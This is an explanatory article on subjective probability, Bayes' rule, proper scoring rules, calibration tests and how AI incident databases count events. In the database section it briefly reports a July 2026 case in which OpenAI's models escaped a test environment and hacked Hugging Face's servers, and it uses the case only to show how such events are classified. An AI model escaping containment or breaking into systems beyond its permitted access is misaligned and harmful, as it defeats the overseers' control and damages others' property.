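# Subjective probability and calibrated forecasting of AI incidents and sudden capability gains

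## What a subjective probability is and how evidence changes it

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given the information they have. Philosophers also call it a degree of belief or a credence. Most forecasts of harmful events involving artificial intelligence (AI), and of sudden jumps in what AI systems can do, are subjective probabilities because there are few comparable past cases to count. Bayesian epistemology is the study of how these probabilities should fit together and change with new evidence. Some of its core ideas come from a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes.

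Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a serious AI incident next year at 10%. She means that she is about as confident of an incident as she would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. An actuary who estimates a 60-year-old's chance of dying within ten years can use records of what happened to many thousands of people between 60 and 70. The forecaster has no such record, because next year will happen only once and some of the AI systems people will use then do not exist yet.

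### Belief and frequency

Not everyone accepts that reading. John Venn, writing in 1876 about the proportion of boys and girls among births, held that a probability is simply the proportion of cases in some class that have a given attribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the problem this creates for single events. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. A year that comes only once also has an incident frequency of 0 or 1, so 10% could never be the right answer. Richard von Mises instead used the frequency that an infinite series of trials would approach, and accepted that single events then have no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person, and by his standard the forecaster's 10% has no meaning either.

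The rival view, that probability is degree of belief, appeared in Augustus De Morgan's work as early as 1847. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), made degree of belief measurable by tying it to bets. A person's probability for an event is the price, as a share of the prize, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the event. If the forecaster means her 10%, $10 is her fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a serious incident happens next year and nothing otherwise.

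Real bets are an imperfect instrument. Some people dislike gambling, some have reasons to hide their opinion, and $100 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Sometimes the event would also spoil the prize: during the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. A wager on a sufficiently severe AI disaster has the same defect. Ramsey, and later the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, got round much of this by working from preferences in general instead of cash bets. Let u stand for how much a person values an outcome. If she is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X happens and C if it does not, then

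P(X) = [u(A) − u(C)] / [u(B) − u(C)].

With B worth 100 units to her, C worth 0 and A worth 10, her probability for X is 0.1.

Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can still use frequencies as evidence. If they know how often an event occurs in a suitable class of cases, and know nothing else relevant, there seems to be no reason for their degree of belief to differ from that frequency. But it can be hard to decide which class is suitable.

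### Coherence and the betting argument

Degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability. None may be negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities must sum to 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens must equal the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti called beliefs that follow these rules coherent, and the best-known argument for coherence is about money.

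An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* can be applied to AI incidents. Someone believes to degree 0.75 that a serious incident will happen next year, and to degree 0.30 that it will not. The two numbers sum to 1.05. If they use these numbers as betting prices, they will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the incident happens, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend $105 and lose $5 whether or not the incident happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. A theorem guarantees that one exists against any set of prices that breaks the rules of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that nobody can construct a Dutch book from a finite number of bets against prices that obey the rules.

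Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the loss is only potential. An incoherent person can decline to bet, or may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. They might even profit, since a person who *sells* both tickets at $75 and $30 gains $5 for certain. The philosopher Alan Hájek showed that this symmetry between sure loss and sure gain disappears if we assume that people accept any bet that looks fair or better than fair to them. Even then, it is odd to fault a belief because of what a bookmaker might do with it.

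A different argument relies on accuracy instead of betting. If we count true statements as 1 and false ones as 0, we can measure the error of a set of beliefs by squaring the gap between each probability and the truth, then adding the squares. If the incident happens, the pair 0.75 and 0.30 has an error of 0.1525, while the coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 has an error of 0.15125. If it does not happen, the errors are 1.0525 and 1.05125. The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that, for any measure of distance with certain intuitive properties, every set of beliefs that breaks the rules of probability has an alternative that obeys them and is closer to the truth however the world turns out. This seems the better of the two reasons for a forecaster, whose job is to be accurate and who may never place a bet.

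Coherence is a weak requirement. A person who gives an AI incident a 10% probability and its absence 90% meets it, and so does a person who gives them 99% and 1%.

### Bayes' rule

A person's prior is the probability they hold before taking a piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is the one they hold afterwards. Under the standard rule for updating, conditionalization, they rule out every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scale up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. This preserves the ratios among the remaining probabilities, which makes sense because evidence that is equally true in two possibilities gives no reason to shift belief between them.

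In this invented example, a forecaster's prior for a serious incident next year is 5%. She then learns that independent testers have broken the main safeguard on a widely used system. She judges that such a finding had a 40% chance of occurring if there will be a serious incident next year, and a 10% chance if there won't. Out of 1,000 equally likely ways the world might be, 50 contain an incident, and the testers' finding occurs in 20 of those. The other 950 contain no incident, and the finding occurs in 95 of them. She rules out the 885 worlds without the finding, which leaves 115. An incident happens in 20 of these, so her probability rises from 5% to 20/115, or about 17.4%.

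Bayes' rule puts the same steps into a formula. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where the bar means "given". Here P(E) is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.115, and the posterior is 0.02 / 0.115, or 17.4%.

Odds make the arithmetic lighter. The odds on an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, p/(1 − p), so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false: here 0.40/0.10, or 4. Then

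posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

and 1 to 19 becomes 4 to 19. To return to a probability, divide 4 by 4 + 19, which again gives 17.4%. The 40% and the 10% have dropped out separately, and only their ratio matters. A finding with chances of 4% and 1% would have moved her just as far.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 1/19 is −2.94, that of 4 is 1.39, and their sum, −1.56, is the logarithm of 4/19. On this scale, log odds, a given piece of evidence is a step of fixed length wherever the forecaster starts. On the scale of probability the same step can look tiny or large:

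| Prior | Log odds before | Log odds after a likelihood ratio of 4 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −5.52 | 0.4% |
| 5% | −2.94 | −1.56 | 17.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.33 | 98.7% |

Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 are infinitely far out on this scale, so no finite step can reach or leave them. This is why Dennis Lindley advised against assigning either value to any factual claim, a principle known as Cromwell's rule.

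If the testers had reported that the safeguard held, that would also have been evidence. The probability of that report was 60% if an incident was coming and 90% if not, a likelihood ratio of two thirds, so the forecaster should have lowered her probability from 5% to 3.4%. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each report, is exactly her prior of 5%. A forecaster who expects, before seeing the results, that her probability will rise on average has made a mistake.

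The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence multiply in the same way, provided the forecaster estimates each one given what she already knows. A second finding of equal strength, from a separate team working on a separate weakness, might bring the odds to 16 to 19, or 45.7%. A second newspaper carrying the same story about the first finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change her forecast. Counting the same event twice can easily make a forecast more confident than the evidence supports.

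### What there is to count

The rule does not supply the initial 5%. The obvious source is the record of past cases, but sources define an AI incident differently. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes that an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm separately, as "hazards". The database described in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) is broader. It includes alleged harm and near harm, and its editors do not rule on every factual claim. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose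 AI* (2025) also includes near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Two counts of AI incidents for the same year can therefore differ even if neither contains an error.

A capability jump is progress on some measure of AI ability far beyond what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of abrupt advances in past technologies, measures such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so it reached that level 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and one of 100 years or more a large one. The size of a jump depends on the curve the analyst fits to the earlier points. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between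 1637 and 1876 shows eleven moderate discontinuities if the analyst fits a linear or exponential curve, but none if the analyst fits a hyperbola.

Even with agreed definitions, the frequencies would be a poor basis for forecasts. Serious cases are few, and AI systems and their use keep changing, so a record from older, weaker systems used by fewer people is doubtful evidence about next year's.

### Reference classes and honest disagreement

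A forecaster who wants a starting frequency has to pick a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a philosopher who wonders whether he will live to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably varies among these classes. The frequencies can't determine which class he should use. Forecasts about AI for next year face the same problem, because next year belongs to several classes: years with AI chatbots in wide use, years early in the history of a powerful technology, and years in which large software systems fail somewhere. A narrower class gives the forecaster fewer past cases, but they resemble the case at hand more closely.

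AI Impacts uses the frequency of sudden jumps in other technologies as a baseline, which evidence specific to AI should raise or lower. Its researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they offer the resulting frequency only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), the group is not convinced by any of the arguments for going above a very low base rate. It notes that many thinkers on the topic disagree, and it regards the question as open.

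Two forecasters can both be coherent, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree. They may start from different reference classes, one at 5% and the other at 20%, and agree that the testers' finding has a likelihood ratio of 4. Their posteriors are then 17.4% and 50%. Or they may share the 5% prior but differ over the evidence. A forecaster who thinks testers break safeguards all the time, regardless of what is coming, might use a ratio of 1.5 and reach a posterior of 7.3%.

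They may also differ about how fast to learn from a record. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out a family of priors that isolates this. Sort each year into one of three kinds: no incident, a minor one, a serious one. If s years have passed and n of them were serious, the probability that the next is serious is

(n + λ/3) / (s + λ),

where λ sets how stubbornly a person holds to the starting value of one third. After twelve years with one serious incident, someone with a λ of 3 says 13.3% and someone with a λ of 30 says 26.2%. After 1,200 years with a hundred serious incidents they would say 8.4% and 8.9%. A long record swamps the prior, and a short one leaves most of the disagreement standing. Forecasters of AI incidents have a short one.

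Objective Bayesians think that evidence largely fixes what a rational person should believe. Some of them would give everyone the same neutral prior by spreading belief evenly over the possibilities where there is no reason to favor any. The usual objection is that the result depends on which quantity the belief is spread over. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, the chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot is 1/2 when belief is spread evenly over the length of the side, 1/4 when over the area of a face, and 1/8 when over the volume. A forecaster who wants to be neutral about when the next incident will come has to make the same choice of quantity, because an even spread over the yearly rate is not an even spread over the waiting time.

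Subjective Bayesians conclude that any coherent prior is permissible, which seems too generous because it treats someone who says 99% for no reason the same as someone who has studied the record. Ramsey, a principal founder of the subjective view, also wanted more than coherence. He imagined someone who habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome, and argued that the best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Calibration is this kind of agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes, and checking it requires a record of many forecasts.

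## How forecasts are scored and what calibration can show

When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of her 10% forecasts come true, about 30% of her 30% forecasts, and so on. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, concludes from research in psychology that people's trust in such forecasts depends partly on calibration. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 that experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated. Weather forecasters make a forecast every day and learn the next day whether it rained, while people who forecast AI incidents usually wait much longer to learn the outcome.

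### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration alone can be easy to achieve. The statistician A. P. Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. The same method works for AI. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla each forecast whether 100 AI products will cause a serious incident next year, and that ten of the products do. Anna says 10% for every product. Ben gives 40% to each of the 20 products he thinks are risky and 2.5% to each of the other 80. Carla picks the same 20 products but gives each of them 70%.

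| Forecaster | Forecast | Products | Incidents | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Ben | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Ben | 2.5% | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Carla | 70% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Carla | 2.5% | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Anna's forecasts don't help an inspector who has time to examine 20 products decide which to choose. Ben's forecasts are sharper, meaning that they spread further from the base rate towards 0% and 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can produce sharp forecasts by answering every question with 0% or 100%. Carla's forecasts are sharper than Ben's because she exaggerates.

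### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of about 0.69.

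Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects her best score if she reports what she believes. Suppose she believes an event has probability q and reports p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on her report, and the first is smallest when p = q. Her expected logarithmic score is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]. The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the lowest point is again at p = q.

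Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying so and only 0.10 for saying 0%. Tournament organizers use proper rules to avoid rewarding such misreporting. The experts who forecast 166 geopolitical events in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) knew they would receive Brier scores, which gave them a reason to state their true beliefs. These rules apply to single probabilities, and *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows that scoring a range of probabilities needs a different approach.

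The two rules treat small probabilities very differently. These are the penalties when an event happens:

| Probability given to the event | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

When an event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% had given it odds about ten times lower than one who said 1%. Her Brier penalty is only 0.018 higher, but her logarithmic penalty is 2.30 higher, which is also the difference between the logarithmic penalties for 1% and 10%.

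The difference between the Brier and logarithmic rules persists over a long record. On 1,000 questions of a kind that resolves yes 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 1% expects a total Brier score of 9.90, and one who always says 0.1% expects 9.98, which is less than 1% worse. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected totals are 56 and 70, so the second forecaster does 25% worse.

*The problem with the Brier score* compares a forecast of zero with one that is low but somewhat wrong. If an event happens 1% of the time, always forecasting 0% earns an average Brier score of 0.0100, which is better than the 0.0101 earned by always forecasting 2.5%. The paper concludes that the Brier score over-encourages forecasts of zero and that nobody should use it to evaluate forecasting systems. This goes a little too far, because always forecasting 1% still scores better than either. But the advantage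 is so small that forecasters have little incentive to work out whether the right number is 1% or 0.1%.

The logarithmic score has the opposite drawback, because a single surprise can decide who wins a tournament. If an event happens that a forecaster gave a 0.1% chance, she is penalized about as much as for ten events she gave a 50% chance, and the penalty is infinite if she gave it 0%.

### Splitting the Brier score

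The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the parts of a Brier score. Put all forecasts of the same value into a group. If the forecast in a group is p and a share s of its events happen, the algebra used above for honest reporting shows that the group's average score is (p − s)² + s(1 − s). Write b for the share of events that happen over all groups together. Because s averages out to b, the average of s(1 − s) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (s − b)². So

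Brier score = average of (p − s)² − average of (s − b)² + b(1 − b),

where each group counts in proportion to its size. Murphy's names for the three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite the name a low value is good. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that are more likely from events that are less likely, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

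| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.0675 |
| Carla | 0.0180 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.0855 |

Carla is badly calibrated but still scores better than Anna, who is perfectly calibrated. Carla's forecasts are also easier to correct. Anyone who has seen her record can read her 70% as 40% and have forecasts as good as Ben's, but relabeling Anna's forecasts won't help anyone identify a risky product.

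The uncertainty term makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people forecast, points out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a mediocre Brier score on questions whose probabilities are near 50%. Good scores are easy to get when events are rare. If only 1% of events happen, someone who forecasts 0% for everything scores 0.01, which looks much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

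A small record also makes the reliability term misleading. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten independent questions has only a 39% chance of seeing exactly one event happen. In the other cases, chance alone makes her look miscalibrated.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Carla might look at her record and decide to say 40% whenever she feels inclined to say 70%. Dawid's 1982 paper proves that a coherent forecaster who sees each result before making the next forecast must already expect to be calibrated, so correcting her forecasts this way makes her incoherent.

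In the theorem, a forecaster states each day the probability of rain tomorrow, based on everything she knows so far. All her forecasts come from a single coherent set of beliefs, updated by conditionalization. Someone else then picks days on which to test her, using any rule that relies only on what she knew before each day's weather, such as choosing the days for which she forecast roughly 30% or the days that followed rain. The theorem is that she must assign probability 1 to the claim that, if the number of test days grows without limit, the gap between her average forecast for those days and the share of them with rain shrinks to zero.

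The proof uses the fact that she cannot predict her own errors. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and call the outcome minus her forecast the error. Whatever has happened so far, she expects the next error to be zero on average. Now divide the error on the first test day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3 and so on, and keep a running total. By her own beliefs the errors are uncorrelated, and none has a variance of more than 1/4, so the variance of the total can never exceed

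¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.41.

A running total whose expected change is always zero is called a martingale. If its variance is bounded, it converges to a finite value with probability 1. A standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

The argument doesn't require the forecaster to know anything about the weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane described a person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and also certain of being perfectly calibrated. The probability of 1 in the theorem is the forecaster's own degree of belief, so it gives nobody else a reason to trust her.

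Dawid thought the result was a problem for the forecaster too. Suppose that each day she names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. Coherence requires her to regard the results as tosses of a fair coin. Even if 80% of the maximums over many years turn out higher than her figures, she must still give a 50% chance that the next one will be higher, because she has already taken the earlier misses into account and must think she did so correctly. In Dawid's words, a coherent forecaster has to "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated".

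Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and the sensible ones know that they might be. A theory that requires them to assign zero probability to being miscalibrated conflicts with Cromwell's rule. Dawid became less confident in coherence as a universal standard. He suggested that a forecaster should treat her own beliefs like statistical software, modifying or replacing them when they clash with the results. He accepted that doing this is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to improve her forecasts.

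Kadane accepted the theorem but disagreed with Dawid's interpretation of it. The theorem assumes a forecaster who has a perfect memory and has decided in advance how she would respond to every possible piece of future data, including meteorological theories that nobody has published yet. Kadane did not find it unreasonable for such a forecaster to believe that she would eventually learn everything about tomorrow's rain that anyone can learn. He added that no finite run of results can contradict a claim about an infinite one, and he asked why she should change anything now if she had already decided how to react to any run.

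Kadane seems right about this ideal forecaster, but his reply still allows real forecasters to correct themselves. People who forecast AI have not worked out how they would respond to every possible discovery. The probabilities they state roughly approximate beliefs they have never fully formed, and a poor record is evidence that the approximation is bad.

Dawid doubted, without ruling it out, that any coherent set of beliefs could remain calibrated whatever happened. David Oakes proved in 1985 that none can. For any fixed method of forecasting, there is a possible climate in which it rains on exactly those days when the method gives rain less than a 50% chance. It then always rains after forecasts below 50% and never rains after the others, so the method is miscalibrated. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing her probabilities partly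 at random. Their procedure is calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even if the person using it knows nothing about the subject. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the forecasts also have resolution.

### How many questions a rare event needs

Forecasts of serious AI incidents often involve small probabilities, where errors are hardest to find. Such errors may also be common. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) argues that faults in a forecaster's model often make improbable events seem less likely than they are.

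Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of n independent questions, and we want to know whether the true rate is 2%. If she is right, the number of events will average 0.01n, with a standard deviation of √(0.0099n). A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects her claim when the count is more than 1.645 standard deviations above this average. To have an 80% chance of catching her if the rate is really 2%, we need this threshold to lie 0.842 standard deviations below the average for that rate, where the standard deviation is √(0.0196n). So

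0.01n + 1.645√(0.0099n) = 0.02n − 0.842√(0.0196n).

Dividing by √n and collecting terms gives 0.01√n = 0.164 + 0.118, so √n is about 28.15 and n is about 792. Roughly 800 questions are enough. An exact calculation asks for slightly more, because the normal approximation is rough when events are so few. The same formula gives the numbers for other rates:

| Forecast | True rate | Independent questions needed | Events expected if the forecast is right |
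|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 70 | 7 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 | 8 |

How well the data distinguish a 2% event rate from a 1% rate depends mostly on the number of events. Each question without an event lowers the odds in favor of 2% by about one percent (a factor of 0.98/0.99), whereas each event doubles them. After 100 questions and no events, the likelihood ratio in favor of 1% is only 2.8. A forecaster who answered 20 such questions a year would need 40 years to complete the test, and her forecasting habits would probably change in that time.

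Records on more ordinary questions are also short. Metaculus examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and simulated the scores its users' average forecasts would have received if they had been perfectly calibrated. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the real one. Metaculus concluded that it had too little data to reject perfect calibration, but did not claim that its users had achieved it. With only 64 questions, a moderately miscalibrated crowd could easily have passed the same test.

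### Questions that move together

Both the calculation of 800 questions and the Metaculus simulation assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI usually are not. Those in the Metaculus analysis covered capabilities, company funding, hardware, legislation and adoption, and a year of unusually fast progress could affect all of these at once. Misjudging the supply of computer chips may also make a forecaster wrong about many of the questions.

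Even a small amount of dependence between incidents can badly distort a calibration test. Suppose that one year in ten brings unusually fast progress, and that nobody can tell in January whether the coming year will be one of them. Each of 800 possible incidents has a 5.5% chance in a fast year and a 0.5% chance in an ordinary year. Then 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%, so a forecaster who says 1% for every question is exactly right on the information available. But she will see about 44 incidents in a fast year and about 4 in an ordinary one, and rarely the 8 used as the benchmark in a calibration test.

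The test would reject her forecasts if 13 or more incidents happened. That would occur in one year out of ten, twice the intended rate, even though her forecasts are calibrated. Now suppose she still says 1% but the true chances are double, at 11% in fast years and 1% in ordinary ones. The test should now reject her forecasts 80% of the time. It would do so in every fast year but in only about 6% of ordinary ones, or about 16% of the time overall.

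Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information about the average rate as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In the example ρ is only 0.023, and the 800 questions are worth about 42. Adding more questions about the same year barely helps, since the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or 44. The forecaster would need about 19 such years to collect the equivalent of 800 independent questions. Even this is optimistic, because fast progress in one year may well continue into the next.

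Dawid's theorem avoids the difficulty because its forecaster sees each result before making the next forecast. After seeing the first few incidents of a fast year, she would raise her later forecasts. Someone who answers 800 questions in January can't adjust in this way. Dawid also discusses J. M. Harrison's 1977 argument that even quantities as unrelated as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury are not independent for a person who is unsure of her own calibration, because she is judging both.

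### Asking people for very small probabilities

A proper scoring rule rewards people for stating what they believe, but many people have no settled belief about whether something has a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and experiments, encountered this problem when it surveyed the American public. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The respondents' median answers were 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

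FRI then showed the same people examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times lower than the original answer, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Because the respondents had both seen examples and switched from percentages to odds, the comparison doesn't show how much each change affected their answers.

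The lower numbers are not necessarily better. When FRI removed the smallest of its examples, it found that several respondents had been choosing the lowest number offered. They may have meant only that the risk was very low, with no particular figure in mind. Anchoring is psychologists' term for the influence of a number that people have just seen. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) tested it on 732 people and found that it changed the average, spread and skew of their stated beliefs. It had less effect on people who gave a whole distribution instead of an average, so asking for distributions may reduce it.

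Examples can also help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000. Karger said he did not know whether examples improve forecasts on average. Researchers can, however, test their methods on questions like this one because the answers are known.

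FRI set out a program of such tests in Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until asked to think about it, and then they exaggerate it. FRI planned to check whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves when they compare very small probabilities, and to measure their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. By September 2024, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger said some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers, though he was not sure the difference would last.

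Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared two ways of asking 1,147 people about uncertain quantities. They either named a value and asked for the probability of exceeding it, or named a probability and asked for the matching value. The second method gave more reliable answers. A researcher could apply it to AI by asking forecasters for the number of incidents that next year's total has only a 1% chance of exceeding, though the study did not test events as rare as the worst AI incidents.

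The best evidence that people can distinguish small probabilities comes from geopolitical forecasting. Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied how much accuracy forecasts lose when analysts replace exact numbers with broad categories. Friedman said in an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained the most from precision when describing very small probabilities, for example when distinguishing 5% from 2%. Both probabilities are far larger than 1 in 30 million. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) consider it unclear how much the methods from their research improve judgments of rare events with severe consequences, because that research used questions that resolved quickly to identify superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

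Inferring people's probabilities from their bets instead of asking for them may not solve the problem, because the inferred probability could differ a good deal from the one they would state. According to *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events but give them too little weight in repeated choices. Immediately after a suicide bombing, people in the study's field data believed that the risk had fallen, yet behaved more cautiously.

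*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' judgments on questions that will not resolve for decades. FRI tested this on questions with short deadlines, where it could check the results. It divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One had no incentive for accuracy, one was paid under a proper scoring rule, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. The method depends heavily on whose judgments people have to predict, and it cannot expose an error that all the superforecasters share.

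## Estimating how often AI incidents happen, including those that never have

Forecasters can start from the record of past incidents instead of intuition. If a kind of incident happens often, they can use the record to estimate its yearly rate and roughly how far off that rate might be. The estimate for a kind of incident that has never happened depends heavily on how many past years the forecaster counts as chances for it to happen.

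### What the databases count

Anyone can submit a case of harm or near harm to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether AI played enough of a part for it to qualify. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is built from news articles. A service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events by labelling each article separately and giving the event the most common label. This method finds many more incidents than the AI Incident Database contains. Stanford HAI reports 435 incidents in the monitor for January 2026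 alone, more than the database has for all of 2025.

The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that returns to the news after two weeks may count twice. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been relabeling older events since. Until it finishes, part of any rise in the monitor's count after that date may come from the change of method.

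How a borderline case is classified depends on who or what labels it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The monitor's entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, classifies this as an incident on the grounds that it disrupted critical infrastructure. A language model wrote that reasoning. Someone could reasonably doubt that Hugging Face is critical infrastructure, although the breach might still qualify as harm to property. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with expert reviewers to test whether automatic labels are consistent enough to track trends.

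### Occurrence, detection and reporting

An incident enters a database only if it happens, somebody notices it and somebody reports it. The expected count is therefore

recorded incidents = incidents that happen × share detected × share of those reported.

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but these totals don't show whether more incidents happened or a larger share was recorded. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happened in 2024, so the database recorded 23.3% of them. The 2025 total would fit a 55% rise in incidents with the same share recorded. It would fit equally well if incidents rose by only 20%, to 1,200, and the recorded share rose to about 30%.

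Other evidence suggests that reporting has changed a good deal. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) adds that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents, especially where media coverage is limited, and that totals for past years keep changing.

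Incidents can enter the database years after they happen. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with the 108 he reported for November 2025 to January 2026. But 36 of the first 50 incidents in the newer batch happened before May, and one is dated 2020. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

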